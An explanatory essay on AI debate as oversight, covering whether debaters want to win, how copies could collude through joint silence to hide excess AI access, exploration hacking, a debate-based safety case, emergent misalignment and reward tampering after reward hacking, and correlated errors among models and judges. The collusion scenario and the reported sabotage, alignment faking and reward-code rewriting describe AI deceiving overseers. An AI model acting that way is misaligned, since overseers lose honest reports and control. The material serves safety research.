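In the 2024 post, Turner gave debate as an example of a technique that assumes an AI is motivated by its training signal. A commenter disagreed and asked Irving or Christiano to settle the matter. The commenter thought that even without the theorems, debate would be a sensible way to train systems whose work is too hard for people to rate directly.

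Irving replied that debate was indeed motivated by modelling agents as optimised to increase their reward, and described it as an attempt to write down "a less hackable reward function". He saw little difference, apart from capability, between a model that training has optimised for reward and one that is itself motivated by reward, because a strong agent will do better if it learns methods that adapt to increase reward in different cases.

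Irving's point is clearest with several judges. A critic that has learned to complain about notation will win with a judge who cares about notation and lose with one who doesn't. A critic that works out what would persuade each judge will win more often over many debates, so training on varied judges should favour it. Its behaviour would be hard to distinguish from wanting to win. Turner could accept all of this and still object that it is a prediction about what training will produce, which someone has to test, and that the critic might adapt in order to win with the judges in training but not elsewhere.

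Another commenter thought debate could be useful even if a developer assumed the worst about what the models want and used it only to make harmful actions harder. Models might also have their own goals but not prefer to collude with other AI systems, for instance because people offered them something in return for honest work.

### The view that opposed behaviour is enough

It may not matter whether a model wants anything. Economists generally treat a preference as a summary of choices, and the disclosure theorems use preferences only to predict what each adviser will show. If a model shows the failed tests whenever the overseer is about to approve a bad change, it makes no difference to the overseer whether the model does so from a wish or from habit.

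This position is strong when debate serves only as a training method. Kenton and colleagues discarded the critic after training, so its later behaviour was irrelevant. The position is also strong when the overseer's cases closely resemble the training cases, because a developer can then measure how often the critic objects without needing a theory of why it does.

Anyone who argues that the advisers only need to behave as opponents, even if they don't want to win, must still specify in which cases. If they must do so in every case the overseer may face, this claim is nearly as demanding as the claim that their preferences are opposed. Nobody can test every case, so confidence about the untested ones has to come from some view of what produces the behaviour. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how far we can trust behaviour measured in training to continue.

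### Two advisers with a goal in common

A shared goal can stop two advisers from exposing each other even when each wants to win. Suppose each has proposed a software change that gives AI agents more access to the company's systems than the task needs. Each has noticed this problem in the other's proposal and knows that exposing it would win the debate, but both want AI agents to have that access.

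Each adviser values a win at 1 and starts with a 50% chance of winning. Exposing the rival raises that chance to 100%, a gain of 0.5. But if either adviser exposes the other, the overseer removes the extra access from both changes, which lowers each adviser's payoff by 0.6. If both expose each other, their chances of winning return to 50%.

| | Rival stays silent | Rival exposes |
|---|---|---|
| **Adviser stays silent** | 0.5 | 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 |
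| **Adviser exposes** | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 |

The entries are the adviser's total utility. If the rival stays silent, the adviser gets 0.5 by staying silent too and 0.4 by speaking up. The same holds for the rival, so joint silence is an equilibrium, and the overseer never hears about the access. The training rewards are zero-sum, because one adviser's chance of winning is always 1 minus the other's, but the theorems are about the utilities, which are not zero-sum.

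The convex hull condition fails here for the same reason it failed when all three drug companies favoured surgery. Any weighted average of the two advisers' utilities still includes the value they both place on access.

An employer in this position could make exposing the rival worthwhile by doubling the prize for winning. A developer who doubles the training reward may not get the same result, because the table contains the value that the trained model places on winning, and nobody knows how to set that to a chosen number.

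Joint silence is fragile, though. If the rival exposes, the access is lost anyway, and the adviser does better by exposing too. If the rival exposes with probability x, silence is worth 0.5 − 1.1x on average and exposing 0.4 − 0.5x, so silence is better only if x is below one in six. Two advisers who know little about each other might not be that confident that the other will stay silent.

Barnes said on AXRP that debate would probably use two copies of one model. The copies might be able to coordinate without exchanging messages, because each can predict the other by asking what it would do itself. If one copy would stay silent, it can expect its rival to do the same.

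Copies of a model also share whatever goals training might leave in it, and only goals that refer to a copy's own role set the copies against each other. "My side should win" does this because "my side" refers to something different for each copy, while "AI agents should have more access" means the same thing to both. If Kenton and colleagues' model, which played both solver and critic, had learned to value reward in whichever role earned it, it would have had no reason to care who won.

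### Whether exploration would end the silence

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) reply to this kind of worry in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs is about an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it.

They reply that a silent adviser gives up reward. In the example, exposing the rival raises the adviser's average reward from 0.5 to 1 if the rival is silent, and from 0 to 0.5 if the rival speaks. The difference, R₁ − R₀, is 0.5 either way, so the training formula always pushes towards exposing the rival. The 0.6 that the adviser loses by speaking doesn't appear in the formula, because training responds to reward and not to what the model values.

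The shared goal can still survive training if it keeps p, the probability that the model tries exposing its rival, low. If p is 10%, each round of training raises the log-odds by 0.045η. If p is one in a thousand, the increase is about 90 times smaller. If p is one in a million, there is a 99% chance that 10,000 debates will include no attempts, leaving training with nothing to strengthen.

In *exploration hacking*, a model avoids trying a behaviour so that training can't reinforce it. Buhl and colleagues therefore require an *exploration guarantee*, meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up strategies that would earn much more reward. One attraction of this approach is that researchers can ask whether some untried behaviour would have scored better, without having to define "scheming" or find out what the model wants.

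They say plainly that they don't know how to get such a guarantee. Their early ideas include:

- training another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring;
- drawing many answers from a trusted model and seeing whether the best of them scores higher;
- freezing one debater and continuing to train its opponent, to see whether the frozen debater's reward falls;
- examining the model's internal workings for signs that it stopped improving because it had stopped exploring.

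Even a perfect guarantee would depend on the judge. More exploration helps only if the reward is roughly right, and some AI judges list counterevidence and then ignore it. With such a judge, exposing the rival might not raise the adviser's chance of winning, and exploration would reinforce its silence. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the argument. They also have to assume that training doesn't get stuck at a mediocre solution, and that the model can't manipulate how training changes its parameters, which they think reasonable for a system only somewhat better than people.

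### After training ends

The pressure on advisers to expose each other lasts only as long as training does. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the success measure that shapes an agent from the states the agent then tries to bring about. The essay points out that if an agent's training has a cut-off, the agent still pursues those states after deployment, but the measure no longer shapes it. If a goal the advisers share survived training, nothing would weaken it afterwards.

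Buhl and colleagues deal with this by continuing to train the models after deployment. Every answer and action still goes through a debate, and the developer retrains the models at regular intervals using the same reward. That limits how long bad behaviour can last but doesn't prevent it from appearing. If the worst single decision loses 2 and the developer retrains after every 50 decisions, up to 100 could be lost before the correction. The plan therefore suits only what they call low-stakes settings, in which a few mistakes can't do unacceptable harm. It gives little protection to an overseer who makes one irreversible decision on the advice of two models that are no longer being trained.

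Their setting is correspondingly limited. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps twelve hours and sends out something like a research paper, and then the developer resets the data centre. They assume that sabotage requires several bad actions, and they treat every remaining error as though the agent had chosen it to do the most harm.

The reset matters because it keeps bad actions from accumulating across runs. If an agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being bad, and sabotage takes roughly five bad actions, there is about a 0.4% chance that a run contains enough of them. If bad actions could accumulate across ten runs, the chance would be 97%. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that separate runs might coordinate even without communicating, because they come from the same underlying system. Two copies of an adviser pose the same difficulty,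 because each can predict the other's silence.

They conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". It is still useful here because it replaces an assumption about what models want with assumptions about exploration, judges and stakes, all of which researchers can study.

### How rewarded behaviour spreads

Training a model on a narrow task can change much more than how it does that task, as MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. This makes Premise 4 less secure. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making tests appear to pass, and then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training where such cheating worked.

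The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and fake good behaviour, none of which the training had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on a tool for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool about 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts then made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

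One remedy was to say in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated but mostly didn't develop the wider misbehaviour. An earlier paper, *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025), reported a similar effect. Models trained to write insecure code without telling the user became hostile and deceptive on unrelated subjects, but models trained on the same code didn't if the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a class.

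So the same behaviour can come with different goals, depending on what the model has reason to think the behaviour means. This matters for debate training because a critic that wins by inventing a fault is doing something much like cheating on a test. Judging by these experiments, telling a critic to be honest while rewarding it for winning, as Kenton and colleagues did, might be riskier than openly telling it to argue one side of a contest. Neither experiment involved debate, so this is a guess that somebody should test.

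The results also matter for the shared-goal example, because debate training could itself give both advisers the same goal, since copies trained together would pick up the same side effects. The advisers might argue as fiercely as ever while this happened, just as MacDiarmid and colleagues' model kept behaving well in chats.

These experiments don't show that models come to want reward as such. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model on a series of increasingly serious ways to game its tasks, then gave it the chance to rewrite the code that calculated its reward. It did so, but in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. A model that simply wanted the highest reward would have done it far more often.

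### Telling a held preference from a performed one

Asking a model whether it wants to win isn't much help. A model that writes "I need to win this debate" may be describing its goal, repeating how debaters talk, or treating the win as a step towards something else. Researchers have to find situations in which a model that wants to win would behave differently from one that only talks as if it does.

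A developer could test whether a critic wants to win by telling it that the judge has already voted and can't change the verdict, then seeing whether it keeps attacking. A critic that cares only about the verdict has no reason to continue, while one that is playing the part of a critic probably will. The developer could also offer an unfamiliar way to win, such as letting a critic trained only on debates about written solutions run a test or ask for a file. A critic that wants to win should start using these options when they help, even though training never rewarded that.

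The developer could also make the adviser give up part of its word limit to show a piece of evidence, and vary how much the evidence improves its chance of winning. An adviser with a stable preference for winning should give up more words for evidence that helps more, and should make similar trade-offs when the subject or the wording changes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* found a gap between fitted utilities and behaviour, so the test has to use what the adviser does in a debate, not what it says it would prefer.

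None of these tests would reveal a shared goal that outweighs winning. To look for one, the developer could give the adviser facts that are equally damaging to its rival, some of which also threaten something the two copies might both value. If the adviser exposes only 60% of the threatening facts but 95% of the others, something other than winning is affecting its choices.

The developer could then change what the adviser expects of its rival. In the worked example, staying silent is the better strategy only if the rival has less than a one in six chance of speaking. If told that the chance is 50%, an adviser that was staying silent to win should therefore start exposing the threatening facts, whereas one that had failed to see their importance should keep omitting them. The hint might also prompt the adviser to look harder, so the developer would need to give the same hint with the harmless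 facts and compare the two changes.

Another check, suggested by Buhl and colleagues, is to freeze one adviser and train the other further. If the frozen adviser's share of wins drops quickly from 50% to almost nothing, the other may have been holding back, or it may just have learned a new trick that works on the judge. Somebody has to read what it is now saying to tell which.

Silence is hardest to detect when it is rare. Even if an adviser reveals the threatening fact in all of 300 trials, its true rate of silence could still be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level. A model that can tell a test from real use could also speak up in every trial and stay silent afterwards, so the planted facts have to appear in the same files and the same form as the evidence in the overseer's ordinary cases.

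## Shared errors and whether diverse training removes them

Two advisers can have exactly opposed interests and still make the same mistake. Suppose the overseer again requires seven passes out of ten tests, and a software change seems to have exactly seven. One of those seven tests never ran. Its log ends with "0 failures" because it checked nothing, and both advisers read this as a pass. The change has only six passes, but the adviser for approval shows seven and the adviser for rejection shows three failures. The overseer therefore approves the change.

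The adviser arguing for rejection had the log and would have gained by pointing out the mistake, but it hadn't detected it. A bounty for exposing omissions therefore wouldn't have helped either.

The value of a second adviser therefore depends on how often both advisers are wrong about the same log. If each misreads 10% of such logs independently of the other, both misread the same log 1% of the time. If they always misread the same logs, this happens 10% of the time, and the second adviser corrects none of the first's errors.

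### Measuring error correlation

*Error correlation* is the degree to which two models err on the same questions and in the same direction. These errors are about facts, so two models can share them even if their preferences cancel out.

The simplest measure scores each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then takes the correlation r between two models' scores. If the models are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that both are wrong, as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) explain in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, is

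p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

With two advisers who each misread 10% of logs and a correlation of 0.5, both misread the same log 5.5% of the time.

This measure treats two different wrong answers as the same. An alternative is to count how often two models gave the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong. That doesn't measure how often they are both wrong. It also depends on the number of options, since two models guessing among three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

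Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that adjusts for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. If both are right on 70% of four-option questions, the expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 3 = 0.52. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so a model that is 51% sure of an answer counts as close to one that is 49% sure of it.

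The table compares the three measures for two models that are each wrong on 30 of 100 four-option questions.

| Pattern of errors | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Correlation of right/wrong scores | Agreement when both are wrong | Accuracy-adjusted similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often wrong together, mostly in the same way | 20 | 16 | 0.52 | 80% | 0.50 |
| Often wrong together, mostly in different ways | 20 | 5 | 0.52 | 25% | 0.27 |
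| Seldom wrong together, mostly in the same way | 10 | 8 | 0.05 | 80% | 0.13 |

An overseer should probably care most about the number of identical wrong answers, because when advisers give the same wrong answer, nothing in their answers indicates a mistake. None of the three measures tracks this number reliably. The accuracy-adjusted similarity also counts agreement on right answers, so it is higher in the second row than in the third, even though the third has more identical wrong answers. It also assumes that independent models would spread their wrong answers evenly across the wrong options, so one plausible wrong option can make two models look more alike.

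For forecasts, researchers can subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) from each model's probability and correlate the errors. But a high correlation can reflect shared ignorance rather than shared mistakes. Two forecasters who always say 50% have identical errors and a correlation of 1, even if nobody could have made better predictions.

All these measures require the right answers, which an overseer usually doesn't have. As a partial substitute, Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, the overseer can tell that they share an error without having an answer key. But this method catches only contradictions, so it would miss the error of the two advisers who misread the log, since both would consistently say that the test passed.

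### What correlated advisers are worth

Suppose n advisers each make an estimate whose error has variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation r. The error of their average then has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An average of m independent advisers would have variance σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Three advisers with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Adding more advisers with the same correlation cannot raise this above 1/0.77, or about 1.3.

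Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have reached about 94%. (The "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed among themselves, so some of the errors may be reasonable readings.)

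The formula is about averages, so it can't show how often every adviser fails at once. Suppose three advisers are each wrong on half the questions, and any two of them are both wrong on a quarter. The errors of any two advisers are then uncorrelated, but all three might be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models mathematics problems and found that all of them failed on 5.2% of these. An estimate based on correlations between pairs of models was only 2.3%. The 5.2% represents just 17 problems, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

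### Errors shared by existing models

The largest comparison is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, HuggingFace's, with 349 models, and Stanford's Helm, with 71. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on HuggingFace, compared with 13% for random guessing, and 60% of the time on Helm, compared with 33%.

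They then estimated how this agreement varied with what the models had in common. The table shows the estimated increase in percentage points.

| Feature of the pair | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Same base architecture | 7.6 | Not estimated |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 | 13.5 |

On Helm, high accuracy was associated with far more agreement between models than a shared developer was. An overseer who chooses the two best models from different companies may therefore get two advisers that make much the same mistakes.

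A developer's name is also an imperfect guide to a model's origins. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with their own measure. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. The more accurate models were more alike. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests that the trend isn't just a result of accurate models failing on the same few hard questions. Faults in the answer key are another possible explanation, since two excellent models would agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

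Correlations can be higher still in forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The three pairwise correlations between the models' errors were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. The outcomes were already known and some may have been in the models' training data, but removing 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen raised the mean slightly, to 0.78.

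Spiro compares this with a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions. Some of the correlation between the models must also reflect events that none of them could have predicted. But the models also shared a bias, since all three overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Three advisers with this bias would all make an unlikely event look too likely.

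Errors overlapped less among the models in *The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025). It gave 500 everyday calculations to ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2, which got between 45% and 63% right. The correlations between their right/wrong scores ranged from about 0.38 to 0.65.

Even these figures may overstate the danger to an overseer, because they treat different wrong answers as the same error. One question asked for the balance of a $50,000 deposit after 18 months of weekly compound interest at 5%. Two models gave the right answer, $53,892.27, while the other three gave $53,908.65, $53,906.50 and $53,890.45. An overseer who consulted any two of those three would have seen that they disagreed.

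ORCA and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* used different tasks and measures, so comparing them doesn't show whether newer models make more independent errors than older ones. Chen's June 2026 results cover more recent models. In a group of 15 that included Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average correlation was 0.46 on a mix of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one. There seem to be no comparable published figures yet for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

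### What might make errors less alike

A developer who wants two advisers that make different errors could use models from different companies, train them on different data, fine-tune them differently or give them different tools. Most of the evidence comes from comparing existing models, which differ in many ways at once, so a low correlation between two models' errors doesn't show which difference caused it.

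Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs from 15 open-weight models in five families, each a developer's series of related models. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read from each model's internal activity whether the model treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

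Suppose two advisers each accept 20% of false claims. By the formula for joint errors, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 by using an adviser from another family cuts the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. If that adviser is slightly less accurate and accepts 25% of false claims, the share rises to 9.5%. A more accurate adviser may therefore be a better choice than one whose errors are less correlated.

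**Separate training runs.** *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports the clearest experiment, which retrained small models from scratch but measured which attacks got past their safety training rather than which questions they got wrong. Attack success had a correlation of 0.985 between models that shared one pretraining run and 0.814 between models from separate runs of the same recipe. If factual errors behave similarly, retraining from scratch would reduce shared errors somewhat, while repeating only the later stages of training would change very little.

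**Fine-tuning.** Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best way to combine five forecasts on 113 questions about world events. The best combination used two forecasts from a version of gpt-oss-120b they had fine-tuned for forecasting, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The fine-tuned model's forecasts differed more from Gemini's than GPT-5's did. But the experiment didn't include the original gpt-oss-120b, so the model may have differed this much before fine-tuning.

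**Data and tools.** None of these experiments measured how much different tools or training data reduce the errors that two models share, but there is a good argument for tools. About two thirds of the errors in ORCA were slips in calculation or rounding, and Herambourg and colleagues recommend leaving exact arithmetic to a dedicated calculator. In the ten-test case, one adviser could read the existing logs while the other ran all the tests again. The second adviser might then notice that one test never starts, even if both models would misread its log the same way. If both advisers used the same faulty test machine, they would still share the errors it caused.

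An overseer can also choose among existing models by measuring how much they differ, without knowing why. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts. To estimate how much structure two models' answers share, they measured how much smaller the answers became when a file-compression program compressed them together rather than separately. They then subtracted the reduction that the answers' length and mix of characters would predict.

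Pairs of models that differed more by this measure chose the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated benchmarks. The average correlation was a modest −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Groups of five models chosen to differ by this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. The method is practical for an overseer because it needs no answer key, but it was tested on questions with definite answers, not on long reports.

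### Critics from the judge's own family

A model acting as judge also shares errors with the models it assesses, so it tends to approve a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same family.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version with an answer key, the Llama model was clearly better, at 51% against 41%. Across all the judges, models more similar to the judge tended to get higher marks, even after allowing for accuracy. Goel and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove similarity causes the higher marks. Testing that would require making a model less similar to the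 judge without making it worse, and nobody has a good way to do this.

Hiding who wrote an answer doesn't stop models from favoring their own errors. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), which used questions about medical images, every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, even though the answers weren't labeled with the model that wrote them.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) had 37 models solve problems and check one another's solutions, and measured how much accuracy rose when only the accepted solutions were kept. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and a checker accepts 90% of its correct solutions. If the checker also accepts 30% of the wrong ones, 82% of the accepted solutions are correct, a gain of 22 points. If the checker shares more of the solver's blind spots and accepts 60% of the wrong ones,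 the gain is only 9 points.

Models gained least from checking their own work, more from a checker in the same family, and most from one in another family. Training models to reason at length reduced the benefit of checking their own work but made them better at checking other families' work. Self-checking may help these models less because they already check their work as they go, leaving less for a further check by the same model to find. Qwen3 models checked their work in 96% of their solutions.

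A second model may also help simply because it is better than the first. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not find significantly fewer errors than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from combining different models. Reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, were no better than those by Opus 4.6.

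In the debate experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critic and the judge always came from the same model family, and the critic still helped in three of the five pairings. In one of these, the critic's model could solve 62.5% of the puzzles by itself and the judge's only 12.5%, so the critic could correct many mistakes. But the solver and the critic were copies of one model, so any error they shared would have reached the judge unchallenged. A critic from another family might have caught some of these errors, but it might also have been harder for the judge to follow. Finding out which effect is larger would require an experiment that varies the critic's family.

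### Whether partial independence is enough

A natural reply is that advisers don't have to be independent to be useful. For the overseer to learn of a mistake, only one adviser has to notice it and be able to show it. If two advisers are each wrong with probability p and their right/wrong scores have correlation r, the second is right on a share

(1 − p) × (1 − r)

of the questions that the first gets wrong. With p at 10%, that share is 56% for a correlation of 0.38, 32% for 0.65 and 21% for 0.77. So a second adviser that adds only a fraction of an independent one might still catch a fifth of the first one's mistakes, which could be well worth the cost of running it.

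Frontier models still have distinct weaknesses. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 was too strict when checking coding work and treated optional conditions as requirements, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research tasks, GPT-5.4 and Gemini were the lenient ones. In Aitchison and colleagues' forecasting test, Grok 4 was the third most accurate model, but removing it hurt the best combination of models more than removing any other model, because its forecasts differed most from those of the other leading models.

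Debate may also make better use of partial independence than voting does. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. A lone dissenter can't change a majority vote, but in a debate it may persuade the overseer by pointing to the relevant article of the law, even if the other fourteen advisers disagree. This works only if the dissenter doesn't adopt the majority's answer first and the overseer can recognise the better argument.

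The reply is weaker for mistakes that nobody notices. An overseer who sees two opponents agree may stop checking, but correlated errors make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. When all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been above 99.9%. A second adviser could even leave the overseer worse off if it catches fewer mistakes than the overseer would have caught by staying suspicious.

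Another drawback of using different models is that they are less evenly matched than two copies of one model. If the adviser arguing for rejection is a weaker model from another company, its errors may be more independent, but it may also lose debates in which it is right. A developer could pair models of similar ability and swap their sides from case to case, which would at least keep the same side from always having the stronger model.

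Opposed incentives might themselves make errors less alike. An adviser rewarded when a change is rejected has a reason to check every passing test closely, and might open a log that ends with "0 failures" and find that the test never ran. The adviser rewarded for approval has no reason to look so closely. This would help with mistakes from inattention, but not with those from a false belief that both models learned in training.

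The correlations in this section all come from models that were trying to give the right answer, so they don't show how often two advisers assigned opposite sides would miss the same thing. A developer could test this by planting misleading logs among ordinary ones and comparing two pairs of advisers, one asked for a neutral reading and the other assigned opposite sides. If the opposed advisers both missed the same planted log less often than the neutral pair did, this would show that opposition reduces shared errors as well as omissions. The developer would also need to count false alarms about sound logs.
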